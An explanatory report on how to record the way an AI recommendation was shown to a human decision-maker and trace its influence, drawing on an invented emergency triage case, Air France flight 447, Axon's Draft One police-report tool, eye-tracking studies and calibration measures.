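# Recording how an AI recommendation was presented, and tracing its influence on a human decision

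## The question an investigator asks after an AI-assisted decision

AI systems advise people who decide on welfare claims, credit, immigration, jobs and medical care. Often a person, the decision-maker, remains formally in charge and makes the decision after receiving the system's advice. The decision subject is the patient, applicant or defendant the decision is about, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system and employs or instructs the decision-maker. When such a decision goes wrong, a hospital inquiry, a regulator or a court may have to establish how far the advice shaped it. How much they can establish depends largely on the records made at the time.

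In an invented case, a woman of 58 comes to an emergency department at night with chest discomfort. A triage tool, which estimates from her notes and test results how urgently she needs care, displays a recommendation to discharge her. The clinician on duty clicks to approve it at 02:14 and sends her home. At 02:55 the laboratory reports a raised level of troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage, in a sample a nurse drew before the patient left. By morning she has had a heart attack, and hospital treatment might have limited the harm. The tool's log has two entries for the visit, "recommendation issued" and "user approved".

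An investigator needs to know a good deal more than that:

- What the clinician saw. The recommendation is the output as the system produced it. The presentation is the form in which it reached her, including wording, layout, timing and defaults.
- How sure the tool appeared to be. The displayed uncertainty may have been greater or smaller than the supported uncertainty, meaning the doubt that the tool's measured performance on comparable patients justified.
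- How hard the screen pressed her towards discharge, or its presentation strength. A discharge order with the box already ticked presses harder than a line of grey text.
- What she thought before the advice appeared, which is her baseline judgement.
- What emerged later, and when. The troponin result is contradicting evidence, but it arrived 41 minutes after she approved.

Two very different nights would leave the same two log entries, "issued" and "approved". On one, the clinician examined the patient, wrote "home, see GP" in the notes, and then opened the tool only because the department requires it. On the other, she planned to keep the patient in until the blood test came back, but changed her mind when she saw a green banner reading "low risk". The "issued" entry shows that the system produced a recommendation, but not that anyone read it, and "approved" could record either considered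 agreement or a reflex click.

### Influence and the pull of automated advice

For the investigator, influence means how much the decision would have differed if the recommendation had been absent or presented differently. Agreement is a poor measure of influence, because a clinician who has already decided on discharge can agree with the tool without being influenced by it. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, the researchers measured whether the final answer matched the advice, but treated a match as alignment, not proof of reliance.

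Approval can also hide a great deal of influence. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, aviation researchers described it first, and others later documented it in clinical decision support. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information against it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The triage case could be either. The clinician may have followed the tool despite a worrying heart tracing on the desk, or forgotten the outstanding blood test because nothing on the screen reminded her of it.

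An AI recommendation can have a large effect on a human decision. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The system was a simulation that the readers took for a new AI product, so the results show how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, not the effect of a tool in use. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment also didn't measure how these readers would have done unaided. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare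 professionals is more informative on that point. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice helped them a great deal, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below the baseline.

None of this establishes what happened at 02:14. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers still got nearly half the images right when the advice was wrong, and about 18% wrong when it was correct. An investigator can infer from these averages that a wrong recommendation could have changed the decision, but not that it did. Asking the clinician will not settle it either, because people's accounts of their own reasons are weak evidence.

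### From data lineage to reviewable decisions

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) data model for exchanging provenance information between systems, treats provenance as a record of where data or an object came from, including who helped to make, shape or deliver it, what they used and what they did. Its three basic types are entities, which are things, documents or ideas; activities, which happen over time and use or produce entities; and agents, which bear some responsibility for what happens. In the triage case, the recommendation is an entity, the clinician's decision is an activity that used it, the discharge order is an entity that the activity generated, and the clinician is the agent.

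PROV also has the relation "wasInfluencedBy", but it is much weaker than the kind of influence the investigator is trying to establish. W3C describes it as a "generic dependency" of one object on another, with no measure of size. It also follows automatically from more specific relations, including usage. If a record states that the decision used the recommendation, the decision was influenced by it in PROV's sense, even if the clinician glanced at the advice and ignored it.

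Derivation is a narrower relation between two entities, and it requires more than a single activity that used one and produced the other. A painting does not normally derive from paint that the artist mixed but never put on the canvas, even though the same activity used the paint and produced the painting. But the model says only that derivation holds by "unspecified means", without explaining how to tell when it does. Anyone who records that the discharge order derived from the recommendation is therefore asserting what the investigator is trying to find out.

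Gamble and Goble (2014), in *Influence Factor*, noticed that PROV had no way to record how much an influencer contributed, and proposed attaching a number between 0 and 1. For a Wikipedia article, they calculated the previous version's influence as the number of words it shares with the new version, divided by the number of words in the previous version. The editor's influence is one minus that. For one revision of an article on United States national forests, the previous version's influence was about 0.987 and the editor's about 0.013. This works because a program can compare two texts word by word, but a discharge order either matches the recommendation or doesn't, and a clinician who ignored the tool could have written the same order. Gamble and Goble thought it less clear how to quantify an input's contribution to the output of a scientific workflow, which is simpler than a clinical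 judgement.

A second line of work applied provenance to accountability. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) introduced the idea of using provenance methods to expose "decision pipelines", meaning the inputs to a decision, its nature and its later effects, often across systems that different organisations run. The paper considers failures such as a faulty sensor whose reading causes disruption several systems away. Records of data flow could help to show whose system caused the harm and who may be liable, or clear an operator who acted properly. For the triage tool, such records would identify the device that supplied the pulse reading, the version of the model that processed it and the company that ran the model. The paper lists staff actions among the context worth recording, but it focuses on data moving between systems.

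Recording this kind of provenance is practical. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, built PROV traces from application logs and used them to generate explanations of credit card decisions and school places. Development took as little as two hours per sentence of explanation. In their credit example, though, software approves or refuses the applicant within seconds and without human intervention. The last step of the triage decision took place in the clinician's head, which the application cannot log.

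Reviewability covers the organisation as well as the data. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, developed it from English administrative law, where courts mostly examine the process behind a decision rather than its merits. They cite a rule that is clearly relevant to the triage case, that a public decision-maker may take advice into account but may not hand the decision over entirely. They borrow the method of treating a decision as a process with points at which someone can keep a record, from commissioning and model building through decision-making to investigation. They do not propose to apply public-law standards everywhere.

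Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording a model's inputs and outputs at the point of use, along with what information the system presents to users and how. They insist on recording "what actually occurs", because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. A hospital protocol may require clinicians to assess the patient before opening the tool, but it does not show that a particular clinician did so. Records can also be missing without any intent to conceal, through what Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity", where the people responsible for a system do not think to record its organisational side.

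They ask for information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will examine it, because indiscriminate logging creates privacy risks and can overwhelm a reviewer. They leave open how to build such records. In *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021) later combined the two ideas for networks of connected devices, with decision provenance as one way to make a system reviewable.

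This report uses "influence provenance", which is not an established term, to mean the recorded evidence that lets someone later trace the difference a recommendation made. Decision provenance covers part of this by tracing the data's path to the screen, and reviewability gives the reason to also record what happened when a person viewed it.

### Two tests of a record

Two papers from 2026 give sharper tests of whether a record is useful to an investigator. Each has a single author, and neither author has yet tried the ideas on real records of people acting on AI advice.

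Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, defines when a record is enough to answer a question. Call the finding D and the record E. E is enough to answer D when there is a procedure f such that f(E) gives the correct truth value of D for every case in scope. If no such procedure exists, even an expert cannot reliably determine from E alone whether D is true. In the example of the two imagined nights, let D be "the clinician had decided on discharge before she saw the recommendation". D is true on the first night and false on the second, but E consists of the same two entries on both. Any procedure that reads only E must therefore give the same answer for both nights, and will be wrong about one of them.

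Janssen argues that findings about specific events and how they relate require a record with two features: a typing, which assigns each recorded event to the category that matters in law, and the relation the finding depends on, such as derivation, authority or validity at a given time.

One of Janssen's four worked examples is the question "Was a human able to intervene?" The answer depends on whether a person held authority at the decision point and had a usable window in which to exercise it. A bare log in Janssen's sense records that an action occurred, when it occurred and whether it was permitted. It doesn't show whether anyone with the power to override could be reached, or how long an override would have taken. At a minimum, the log must also record the state of authority at the decision point and its relation to the intervention window. To establish that the clinician in the triage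 case could have declined the recommendation, an investigator needs a record of whether her login allowed it, whether declining required a consultant's signature and a consultant was available, and how many minutes passed between the recommendation being displayed and the discharge taking effect.

Securing the log does not help an investigator determine how the recommendation influenced the decision. A cryptographic seal can establish only that nobody altered "user approved" afterwards. On Janssen's reading, statutory logging duties do not on their face require the missing features.

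The argument has limits, some of which Janssen states. The two features are necessary but not sufficient, since a well-structured record can still be incomplete or dishonest. Their necessity follows from Janssen's definition of the bare log as lacking the information that each finding needs, so the interesting question is how many real logs are that bare. A planned experiment would give one panel of experts an action log, a second panel the log with provenance added, and a third a record with both typing and relations, then count how often each panel resolves the same findings correctly. If the first panel does as well as the third on findings that depend on relations, the criterion is false or trivial. Janssen reports no results yet.

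Janssen limits the criterion to findings settled by events, authority and relations. Influence does not fit well because it also depends on what the clinician would have done without the advice, a situation that never occurred. The criterion is better suited to evidence from which someone might infer influence, such as whether a warning was on the screen before she clicked.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) addresses a different failure, in which a record looks complete but is of little use or untrue. It calls a decision record sufficient if its statements are accurate and if someone with no other material than the record and its cited items could explain the decision, tell what others may rely on it for, reach it again or find out why nobody can, and challenge it. Brandes distinguishes four properties that are easy to confuse. They apply to a fuller approval form for the triage case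 as follows.

| Property | Meaning | What can settle it | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The required parts are present, filled in and consistent | An automatic check | The form has a time, a name and some text under "reason" |
| Adequacy | The answers are specific enough to use | A reader | The reason concerns this patient and would not fit any other |
| Fidelity | The record is true of what happened | Something outside the record | The clinician did write her own assessment before opening the tool |
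| Merits | The decision was right | A judgement on the decision itself | Discharge was sound on the information available at 02:14 |

To see what automatic checks catch, Brandes wrote three synthetic decision records and derived 164 variants from them, each with one defect. The first check compared each variant with the format's schema, a machine-readable list of required parts and permitted values. It rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required top-level property and none of the other 113. Those had emptied answers, missing specialist fields or parts that contradicted each other, and three further checks caught them. Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, so the proportions are not evidence about records in use, as Brandes acknowledges.

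The individual constructed records matter more. One passes the schema with all 19 answer fields empty. Another falsely reports a disputed labelling decision as unanimous, with the dissenting vote rewritten as agreement, and passes all four checks. It would pass any other check that uses only the record, because a true record of the same form would look the same. A third accurately documents a decision that misapplied a rule. It also passes, but a reader who applies the stated rule to the listed evidence will find the mistake, which is why a record can be sufficient even when the decision is wrong.

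The paper's only real material is 25 statements of reasons that online platforms published under the EU's Digital Services Act. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades. Eighteen of them (24 on a stricter reading) had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The sample is small and no independent person repeated the grading, but it does show that a platform can fill in a required field without giving the required information.

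A hospital would run the same risk if it responded to the triage case by adding a compulsory box for the clinician's baseline judgement. The clinician could fill it in after reading the advice, and the form would still pass every check. The hospital would need a second record to detect this, from a party the clinician does not control, as Brandes recommends for testing fidelity. The obvious candidate is a log from the display software showing when the recommendation became visible.

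## Recording what the decision-maker saw

A log of when the recommendation became visible would help the investigator in the triage case, but it would not show what the recommendation looked like on screen. A recommendation passes through several pieces of software between the model and the clinician, and any of them can change it. An entry such as "recommendation issued" does not distinguish between what the model produced, what the software sent to the clinician's device, what the screen displayed, and what the clinician paid attention to.

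Suppose the triage model output "Low risk. Discharge if the second troponin is normal." The software linking the tool to the patient record had room for only one short field, so it sent just "Low risk" and a code for discharge. The screen displayed these as a green banner above a line of grey text giving the tool's error rate. The clinician read only the banner. If the hospital had kept only the model's output, an investigator would conclude that she ignored a condition she was never shown. An investigator who had only an image of the banner would blame the model for the linking software's omission.

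| Fact | What captures it | Where capture fails |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produced | The verbatim output, with the input and model version | The log keeps only a category or score, or leaves out text that a filter removed |
| What the software sent | The message as the clinician's device received it, with the time | Software on the device reformats or hides part of it, or it arrives after the decision |
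| What the screen rendered | A log of the interface's state, a screenshot or a video | Part of the advice was below the visible area, behind another window or switched off in the user's settings |
| What the person attended to | Scrolling, opened panels, time on screen, gaze, remarks made at the time | Someone can look without reading, and read without understanding |

### Air France flight 447

Air accident investigators have had to separate these facts for a much simpler kind of advice. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by France's air safety investigation authority, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05. The captain was resting,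 and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat raised the nose too far. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning the airflow over the wings could no longer hold it up. Neither co-pilot recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28.

The investigators wanted to know what part the flight director had played. This system calculates the control input needed to follow a selected flight path and displays it as two green crossbars in the centre of each pilot's main screen. The horizontal bar shows whether to raise or lower the nose. The bars are a recommendation, which the pilot may follow or ignore.

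When the airspeed readings became inconsistent, the flight director's crossbars disappeared, but it stayed engaged. The bars reappeared automatically whenever its operating conditions were met again. They came back at 02:10:47, four seconds before the main stall warning began, with a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute and a slight nose-up order. They stayed until 02:11:40 and returned for six seconds at 02:12:52. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, so the recommendation contradicted what the pilot needed to do.

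The flight data recorder stored about 1,300 parameters, including whether the crossbars were on each pilot's screen. It did not store the crossbars' position, which was the actual recommendation. The recorder took its main airspeed value from the left-hand display. If that value became invalid, the recorder switched to the right-hand display without marking the change, so a single column of numbers could come from two instruments.

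To find out what the pilot on the right had seen, the investigators had to calculate it:

1. They worked out which airspeed his side was receiving, using failure messages from the flight management computers, maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent by radio, and the flight data. The computers' messages had no accurate times, so the investigators matched them to the other recordings.
2. They could only partly establish when the probe on his side was frozen. They therefore drew up two histories, one with the longest possible blockage and one with the shortest, and could not tell which was more likely.
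3. They recalculated the flight director's orders from these airspeeds and the recorded modes, which define what the system is trying to achieve, such as holding a rate of climb.
4. They plotted the highest and lowest possible positions of the horizontal bar against the pilot's recorded movements of the control stick.

The reconstruction gave a range of positions, which was narrow for some periods. For two short periods, of four and ten seconds, the investigators could establish only the upper limit. In a paper for a seminar of air safety investigators, BEA staff wrote that they understood what had happened within hours of reading the recorders, but needed this extra work to have a chance of understanding why (BEA, 2012). They turned the reconstruction into an animation for the human factors group, which studied the crew's behaviour. The animation showed how fast events had followed one another,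 but the group did not base its analysis on it.

BEA concluded from the reconstruction that "it seems likely that the flight director exerted an influence". On average, the aircraft symbol had stayed just above the horizontal bar, as one would expect if the pilot was trying to follow it under a heavy workload. The investigators also thought that the bars' disappearance and return could have made them more credible, since a pilot might assume that the system displays only valid orders. But although they had reconstructed most of what the screen displayed, they could not establish what the pilot paid attention to. They were not certain that the crew followed the bars during the stall warning, or even noticed them disappear and return.

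The recorders kept no image from the weather radar, so the investigators used satellite pictures to infer what the crew might have seen. A few minutes before the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot changed the radar's gain, or sensitivity, from "calibrated" to "max" and then suggested a change of course. The new radar image apparently looked different enough to change the plan. A record of the storm alone would not explain that decision, because the gain setting also affected what appeared on the screen.

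The screen for fault messages had seven lines. When there were more messages than would fit, an arrow appeared, and the crew had to clear the first ones to see the rest. Nobody could establish whether the crew had cleared any, so the investigators reconstructed the screen assuming they had not.

The cockpit voice recording independently supported one calculation. A simulation of the maximum recommended altitude, using a default setting that the investigators assumed the crew had left unchanged, produced a local peak of 37,500 feet at about 01:50. At 01:52 the pilot told the captain that the figure had "moved to three seventy-five", pilots' shorthand for 37,500 feet. The remark supports both the calculation and the conclusion that the pilot had read the display. Few of the other reconstructed displays had similar evidence to check them against.

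BEA asked European and US regulators to require recorders to store the crossbars' position and the flight information displayed on the right as well as the left. It also asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to require passenger flights to carry an image recorder covering the whole instrument panel, with strict confidentiality rules. Images would show the displays directly and would also show any attempt to re-engage the autopilot, which the existing recorders could not reveal. BEA noted that ten years of similar recommendations had brought no real progress. Pilots' objections to cockpit cameras are part of a wider dispute about privacy.

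### Ways to capture a screen

For the triage tool, the simplest method is to store the model's output word for word. The record should include the exact input, the version of the model and the settings that affect its answers. It should also include the version of the interface, because the same output may appear as a banner in one release and a line of text in the next. This record is compact and searchable, and it would show whether the original advice included the condition about the second troponin, but not whether that condition appeared on the screen.

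A second method is to log the state of the interface. Each time the screen changes, the software records the elements present and their contents, the window size, the scroll position, and which panels are open. An investigator can later feed this log into the same version of the interface to redraw the screen. The log takes up little space and can cover the whole session, including a warning that appeared and vanished before the clinician clicked. For the log to remain usable, the hospital must keep the old interface working, along with its fonts, images and style rules. If a style rule that turned the banner green is missing, the redrawn screen will show the correct text with the wrong emphasis.

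The fault-message screen on flight 447 illustrates another weakness of redrawing screens from a log. If the log omits an action that changes the display, such as clearing a message, the redrawn screen is only a guess at what the person saw. A deployer can look for such gaps by taking occasional screenshots during normal use and comparing them with the redrawn versions.

A screenshot records the colours, position and relative size of everything in the picture, and it can be viewed without running old software. A judge or patient can understand it without technical help. Its main weakness is that it captures only one moment, so a screenshot taken when the clinician clicks "approve" will miss a warning that disappeared ten seconds earlier. It also leaves out text she had scrolled past and any explanation that appears only when the cursor rests on an icon. Some web tools produce a "screenshot"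 by redrawing the page in the background, so the image may not match what the monitor showed. An image of the tool's own window may also not show that the patient record was covering half of it.

Video also records the order of events and how long each lasted. A recording of the clinician's screen could show that the banner appeared before she opened the notes, that she moved the cursor to "decline" and back, and that the discharge box was ticked before she touched it. A camera in the room could show who was beside her. But video is laborious to search, takes up far more storage than a log, and records other patients' details and the clinician's behaviour along with the advice.

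Radiology has had a standard form of the second method for many years. DICOM, the international standard for storing and exchanging medical images, includes an object called a presentation state, which refers to the original image rather than copying it and stores instructions for displaying it. These cover the brightness range, zoom, visible area, and any rotation or annotations. The brightness range matters because a CT scan distinguishes many more levels of density than a screen can usefully show at once, so a setting chosen for soft tissue can hide a small lung nodule that a lung setting makes obvious. Another workstation can apply the stored instructions to reproduce the view, and DICOM also defines how monitors should display shades of grey so that the result looks similar on different equipment.

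A presentation state could preserve the view in which a radiologist saw, or could not have seen, a mark that an AI system placed on a scan. But the workstation has to save it at the right moment, and one saved view cannot document the whole sequence, because radiologists move through hundreds of image slices and change the settings as they go. The record must also identify which AI result was displayed over the image and whether the radiologist had switched the marks off. DICOM's equivalent of a screenshot, called a secondary capture, stores the picture itself, but the view can no longer be adjusted.

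For the triage tool, a sensible minimum would be the verbatim output with its versions, a log of interface changes, and one screenshot at the moment of approval. Reviewers can use the screenshot to check the log, which also covers the minutes the screenshot misses. Continuous video is harder to justify for routine decisions, though a hospital might use it in a short trial to find out what its logs leave out.

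### Why running the model again is a poor substitute

If the hospital kept none of this, it might ask the supplier to run the model again on the same patient. The investigators of flight 447 did something similar with the flight director. It helped that the system followed fixed rules, so the same inputs led to the same orders. But because one airspeed was not fully known, they could only work out a range of possible orders.

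Recovering the inputs is also the first difficulty in re-running an AI system. By the time anyone investigates, the patient record includes the later troponin result and heart attack. A re-run must use the record as it stood when the tool ran, along with any documents the tool retrieved and any hidden instructions the supplier added to the request. If the hospital has saved all of these, a simple risk score or a fixed statistical model may well reproduce its output exactly.

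A large language model often won't give the same recommendation when it is run again on the same input. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Most products then choose partly at random, which is called sampling. If "discharge" has a probability of 0.6 and "observe" 0.4, two runs can easily recommend different things. Engineers can reduce this variation by always choosing the most probable token, or by storing the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices.

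Small numerical differences can still change the result. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 to 0.3 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.6. A model performs many such additions, and the hardware may group them differently depending on the type of chip or how many other requests it is handling. The difference usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model outputs. The rest of the text can then change too, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

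The hospital also may not be able to obtain the same system. A supplier may change the model, its instructions or its safety filters without changing the product name, or may retire the model. A version number in the log helps only if it identifies all of these parts and the supplier has kept them.

If an investigator re-runs the preserved system 200 times on the saved input and it recommends discharge every time, that is good evidence that it recommended discharge that night. If it recommends discharge only 120 times, the investigator learns how unstable the advice was, but not which recommendation the clinician read. Even 200 matching recommendations may differ in wording, and a phrase such as "safe to go home" could have affected the clinician's decision.

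### Draft One and the missing first draft

Police reports are an example of what happens when a supplier does not keep the output. Draft One, from the US company Axon, drafts a narrative from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer edits it and signs the report. The draft does not recommend a decision, but it may shape what the officer tells prosecutors and courts, and someone may later need to know which words the software wrote.

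In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns against the use of AI to write police reports, published an investigation based on police records, emails, software settings and Axon's manuals. It found that Axon's software, Draft One, discarded each draft once the officer had copied the text into a report and closed the window, and that nothing recorded which passages the officer had written. If a report contained an invented threat or a biased phrase, nobody could tell from the records whether the officer or the software had written it. Nor could anyone tell whether Draft One would have interpreted the same recording differently on a second attempt.

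An Axon product manager explained at a recorded roundtable why the company doesn't keep the AI's first draft. "We don't store the original draft and that's by design", he said, because Axon did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon manager compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report while typing it. EFF objected that only one person writes in a word processor, whereas here a company's software writes the first version and an officer changes it. That objection is persuasive for tracing influence, because the software's first draft is the only direct evidence of what the officer was given.

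Axon's logs recorded when an officer requested a draft and signed the statement acknowledging its use. EFF's claim that there was "no meaningful way to audit" the product is therefore fair only if it means that nobody could compare the draft with the report, since use of the product did leave a trace. Finding the reports was also difficult. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months because its officers had to include a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon also tracked which reports were drafted with the tool, and exported the data for one Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

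California then passed SB 524. According to EFF, which supported the law, it requires police to disclose on a report that AI wrote all or part of it, requires departments to keep the first draft, and bars suppliers from selling or sharing the information that police provide. While the bill was pending, EFF quoted it as requiring departments to keep that draft for as long as the final report. When the governor signed it, EFF pointed out that departments using Draft One would have to get Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves, or stop using it.

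Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on 18 May, describes an option to retain original drafts, which Axon added to support new legislation requiring departments to keep them. The option is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. Administrators can also now run a report on the tool's use across all officers, so one of EFF's complaints about finding out who uses it no longer holds.

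When a department turns retention on, the system saves only the first unedited draft, which the officer reviews before inserting it into the report editor. Comparing this draft with the final report shows the overall changes, but not their order or any wording the officer tried and abandoned. Before inserting a draft, the officer can also ask for a shorter or longer one or add details, and the guide is unclear about whether the system keeps the resulting text.

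The saved draft also differs from what appears in the editor. Departments can have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, to make officers read the text. The software adds these sentences and any standard header or footer after the officer leaves the preview, so the saved draft contains none of them. Reconstructing the editing screen would require knowing the department's settings on that day. Axon's log of settings changes helps with this, but the guide does not describe any record of which absurd sentences a particular officer saw.

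A saved draft can also mix the officer's words with the machine's. Before Draft One writes anything, the officer can dictate or type extra details, which the software works into the narrative. Axon records that the officer added details but does not store the dictation or typed notes. A sentence in the first draft that has no basis in the recording might therefore come from the officer, or the model may have invented it. Re-running the system cannot show which, because part of the input no longer exists.

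A further setting in Axon's evidence system lets a department have drafts deleted automatically once all the linked recordings have been deleted. Axon warns departments against this option if they must keep reports longer than recordings. If a rule requires drafts to be kept as long as the report, a department could turn on draft retention and still lose drafts too soon.

### Evidence of attention

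Ordinary interface logs can provide some evidence of what a person read. If the triage tool placed its warning at the bottom of a panel and the clinician never scrolled down, she almost certainly did not read it there. If she did scroll down, she may have read it or just scrolled past it to reach the button. The same applies to a panel that a user must open. These logs are therefore better evidence that someone did not read the information than that they did, provided it was not also available on another screen or from a colleague.

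Dwell time, meaning how long something stayed visible, is similar. A very short time shows that the clinician didn't read all of the text, since nobody reads 200 words in one second. A long time is ambiguous, because the clinician may have spent 90 seconds reading or talking to a nurse. Accurate clocks matter here too, especially when different systems record the recommendation and the click. The flight 447 investigators aligned the cockpit sound with the flight data to within about a tenth of a second by matching alarms that appeared in both recordings. A hospital could align its logs the same way, using an event that two of its systems record.

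Some designs require a person to complete a task that involves reading the text. In Axon's Draft One, officers cannot copy the whole draft or submit the report until they have removed the absurd sentences inserted into it. A department can also require officers to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Both requirements provide only weak evidence that an officer checked the report. Axon counts moving words around as a change, so an officer could meet the minimum without correcting anything. Finding a sentence about squirrels shows that the officer looked through the text, but not that they compared a plausible account of an arrest with the recording. EFF also found that a software fault had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

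An investigator who knows the officer's permissions on that date can determine whether he could have checked the draft against the footage in the system. In Axon's system, a new role by default lets its holder use transcripts but not watch the underlying video.

Eye tracking comes closest to measuring attention directly. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that advises hospital staff on changes to nurses' shifts. Twelve ward managers or assistant managers and four registered nurses wore eye-tracking glasses and talked through their thinking as they used two versions of the tool, in varying order. Each version gave six pieces of advice, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift had too many staff, and participants could accept or decline each one. One version added a short reason under each piece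 of advice.

The explanations changed where people looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan, which the advice proposed to change, fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Yet participants accepted an average of 4.50 pieces of advice with explanations and 4.44 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence in their decisions also hardly differed.

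Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, but the figures are equally consistent with participants checking less than they should have. Part of the shift towards the advice is expected, because the explanations added text to read there. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect on acceptance, and participants could have accepted different pieces of advice without changing the average. Wearing the glasses and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than they would be on a busy ward.

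This result is useful to an investigator because it shows that where people look can change without a change in what they decide. A record of the planner's eye movements would show that explanations had drawn attention away from the plan, which a log of accepted advice would miss. But the eye-movement record would not establish that the explanations had changed the decision.

Attention does not guarantee understanding either. In another part of the study, participants used forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences, with a shaded band that widened on days when the forecast was less certain. The researchers scored their answers from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed days and wrongly named ones. Participants averaged at least 0.94 when asked which days needed action, but between 0.28 and 0.50 when asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, even though the question had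 directed them to the band and an information button explained how to read it.

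## Recording the uncertainty attached to the recommendation

Suppose the triage tool's green banner had also included a number, so that the 02:14 screenshot showed "Low risk, 95% confidence". An investigator would then know what uncertainty the tool displayed, but whether the number misled the clinician would depend on what kind of number it was and how often the tool had been right when it displayed 95% for other patients.

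### Six meanings of "confidence"

Suppliers use the word for several different outputs, and a log field called "confidence" could hold any of them.

| Output | What it is | What the record needs beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw classifier score | A number the model calculates for each option. A higher score means a stronger preference, but 0.95 need not mean right 95% of the time | The model version and the score at which the tool recommends discharge |
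| Calibrated probability | A score that the developer has adjusted to match how often past answers were right | The method of adjustment, and the cases and dates behind it |
| Prediction set | A list of options that includes the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90% | The whole list and the chosen share |
| Token probability | The probability a language model gave to a word it wrote, such as "discharge" | The probabilities of the other options, and any text the model wrote before its answer |
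| Stated confidence | A figure the language model writes when someone asks how sure it is | The exact request that produced it |
| Hedge | A phrase such as "probably" or "cannot rule out" | The exact wording, and what readers take it to mean |

A language model's stated confidence looks like a classifier's score but is produced differently. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that it is just more generated text, because the model has "learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". That goes a little far, since stated confidence does rise with accuracy in some experiments, but it is a good reason not to treat the figure as a measurement. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), earlier evaluations also found that the wording of the request has large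 effects on the figure and that no way of asking works best everywhere. A log entry of "95" therefore means little unless the log also includes the request that produced it.

Developers can also correct a model's confidence without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen using past cases, before converting them to probabilities. Conformal prediction instead produces a prediction set, which can contain several options. In a simple version, the developer takes 99 past cases not used in training and, for each, subtracts the probability the model gave the correct answer from 1. The developer then finds the 90th smallest result, say 0.70. For each new patient, the tool lists every option with a probability of at least 0.30 (1 minus 0.70). If the model gives discharge 0.55, observation 0.35 and admission 0.10, the set contains discharge and observation.

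As long as new patients resemble the past ones, such sets will include the correct option at least 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over all patients, so the sets can omit the correct option much more often for a particular group. The guarantee also helps the clinician only if she sees the whole set. If the screen displays only "discharge", she can't tell that observation was also in the set.

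### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many cases. In a well-calibrated system, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

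ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in band m, and confₘ and accₘ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that band.

In an invented example, the triage tool made 1,000 discharge recommendations, and each counts as right if the patient had no serious heart problem within 30 days. The top band had 400 recommendations with an average confidence of 95%, and 81% of them were right. The other 600 had an average confidence of 65%, and 70% were right. The differences between confidence and accuracy are 14 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.14 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.086.

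ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. Subtracting overall accuracy from overall confidence does, but here the difference is only 2.6 points because overconfidence in one band partly cancels underconfidence in the other. An investigator with either summary alone would miss the 14-point error in the band that the clinician's screen came from.

ECE also changes with the choice of bands, so some researchers prefer the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses at four-option questions and states 25% each time will score 0.1875 on average.

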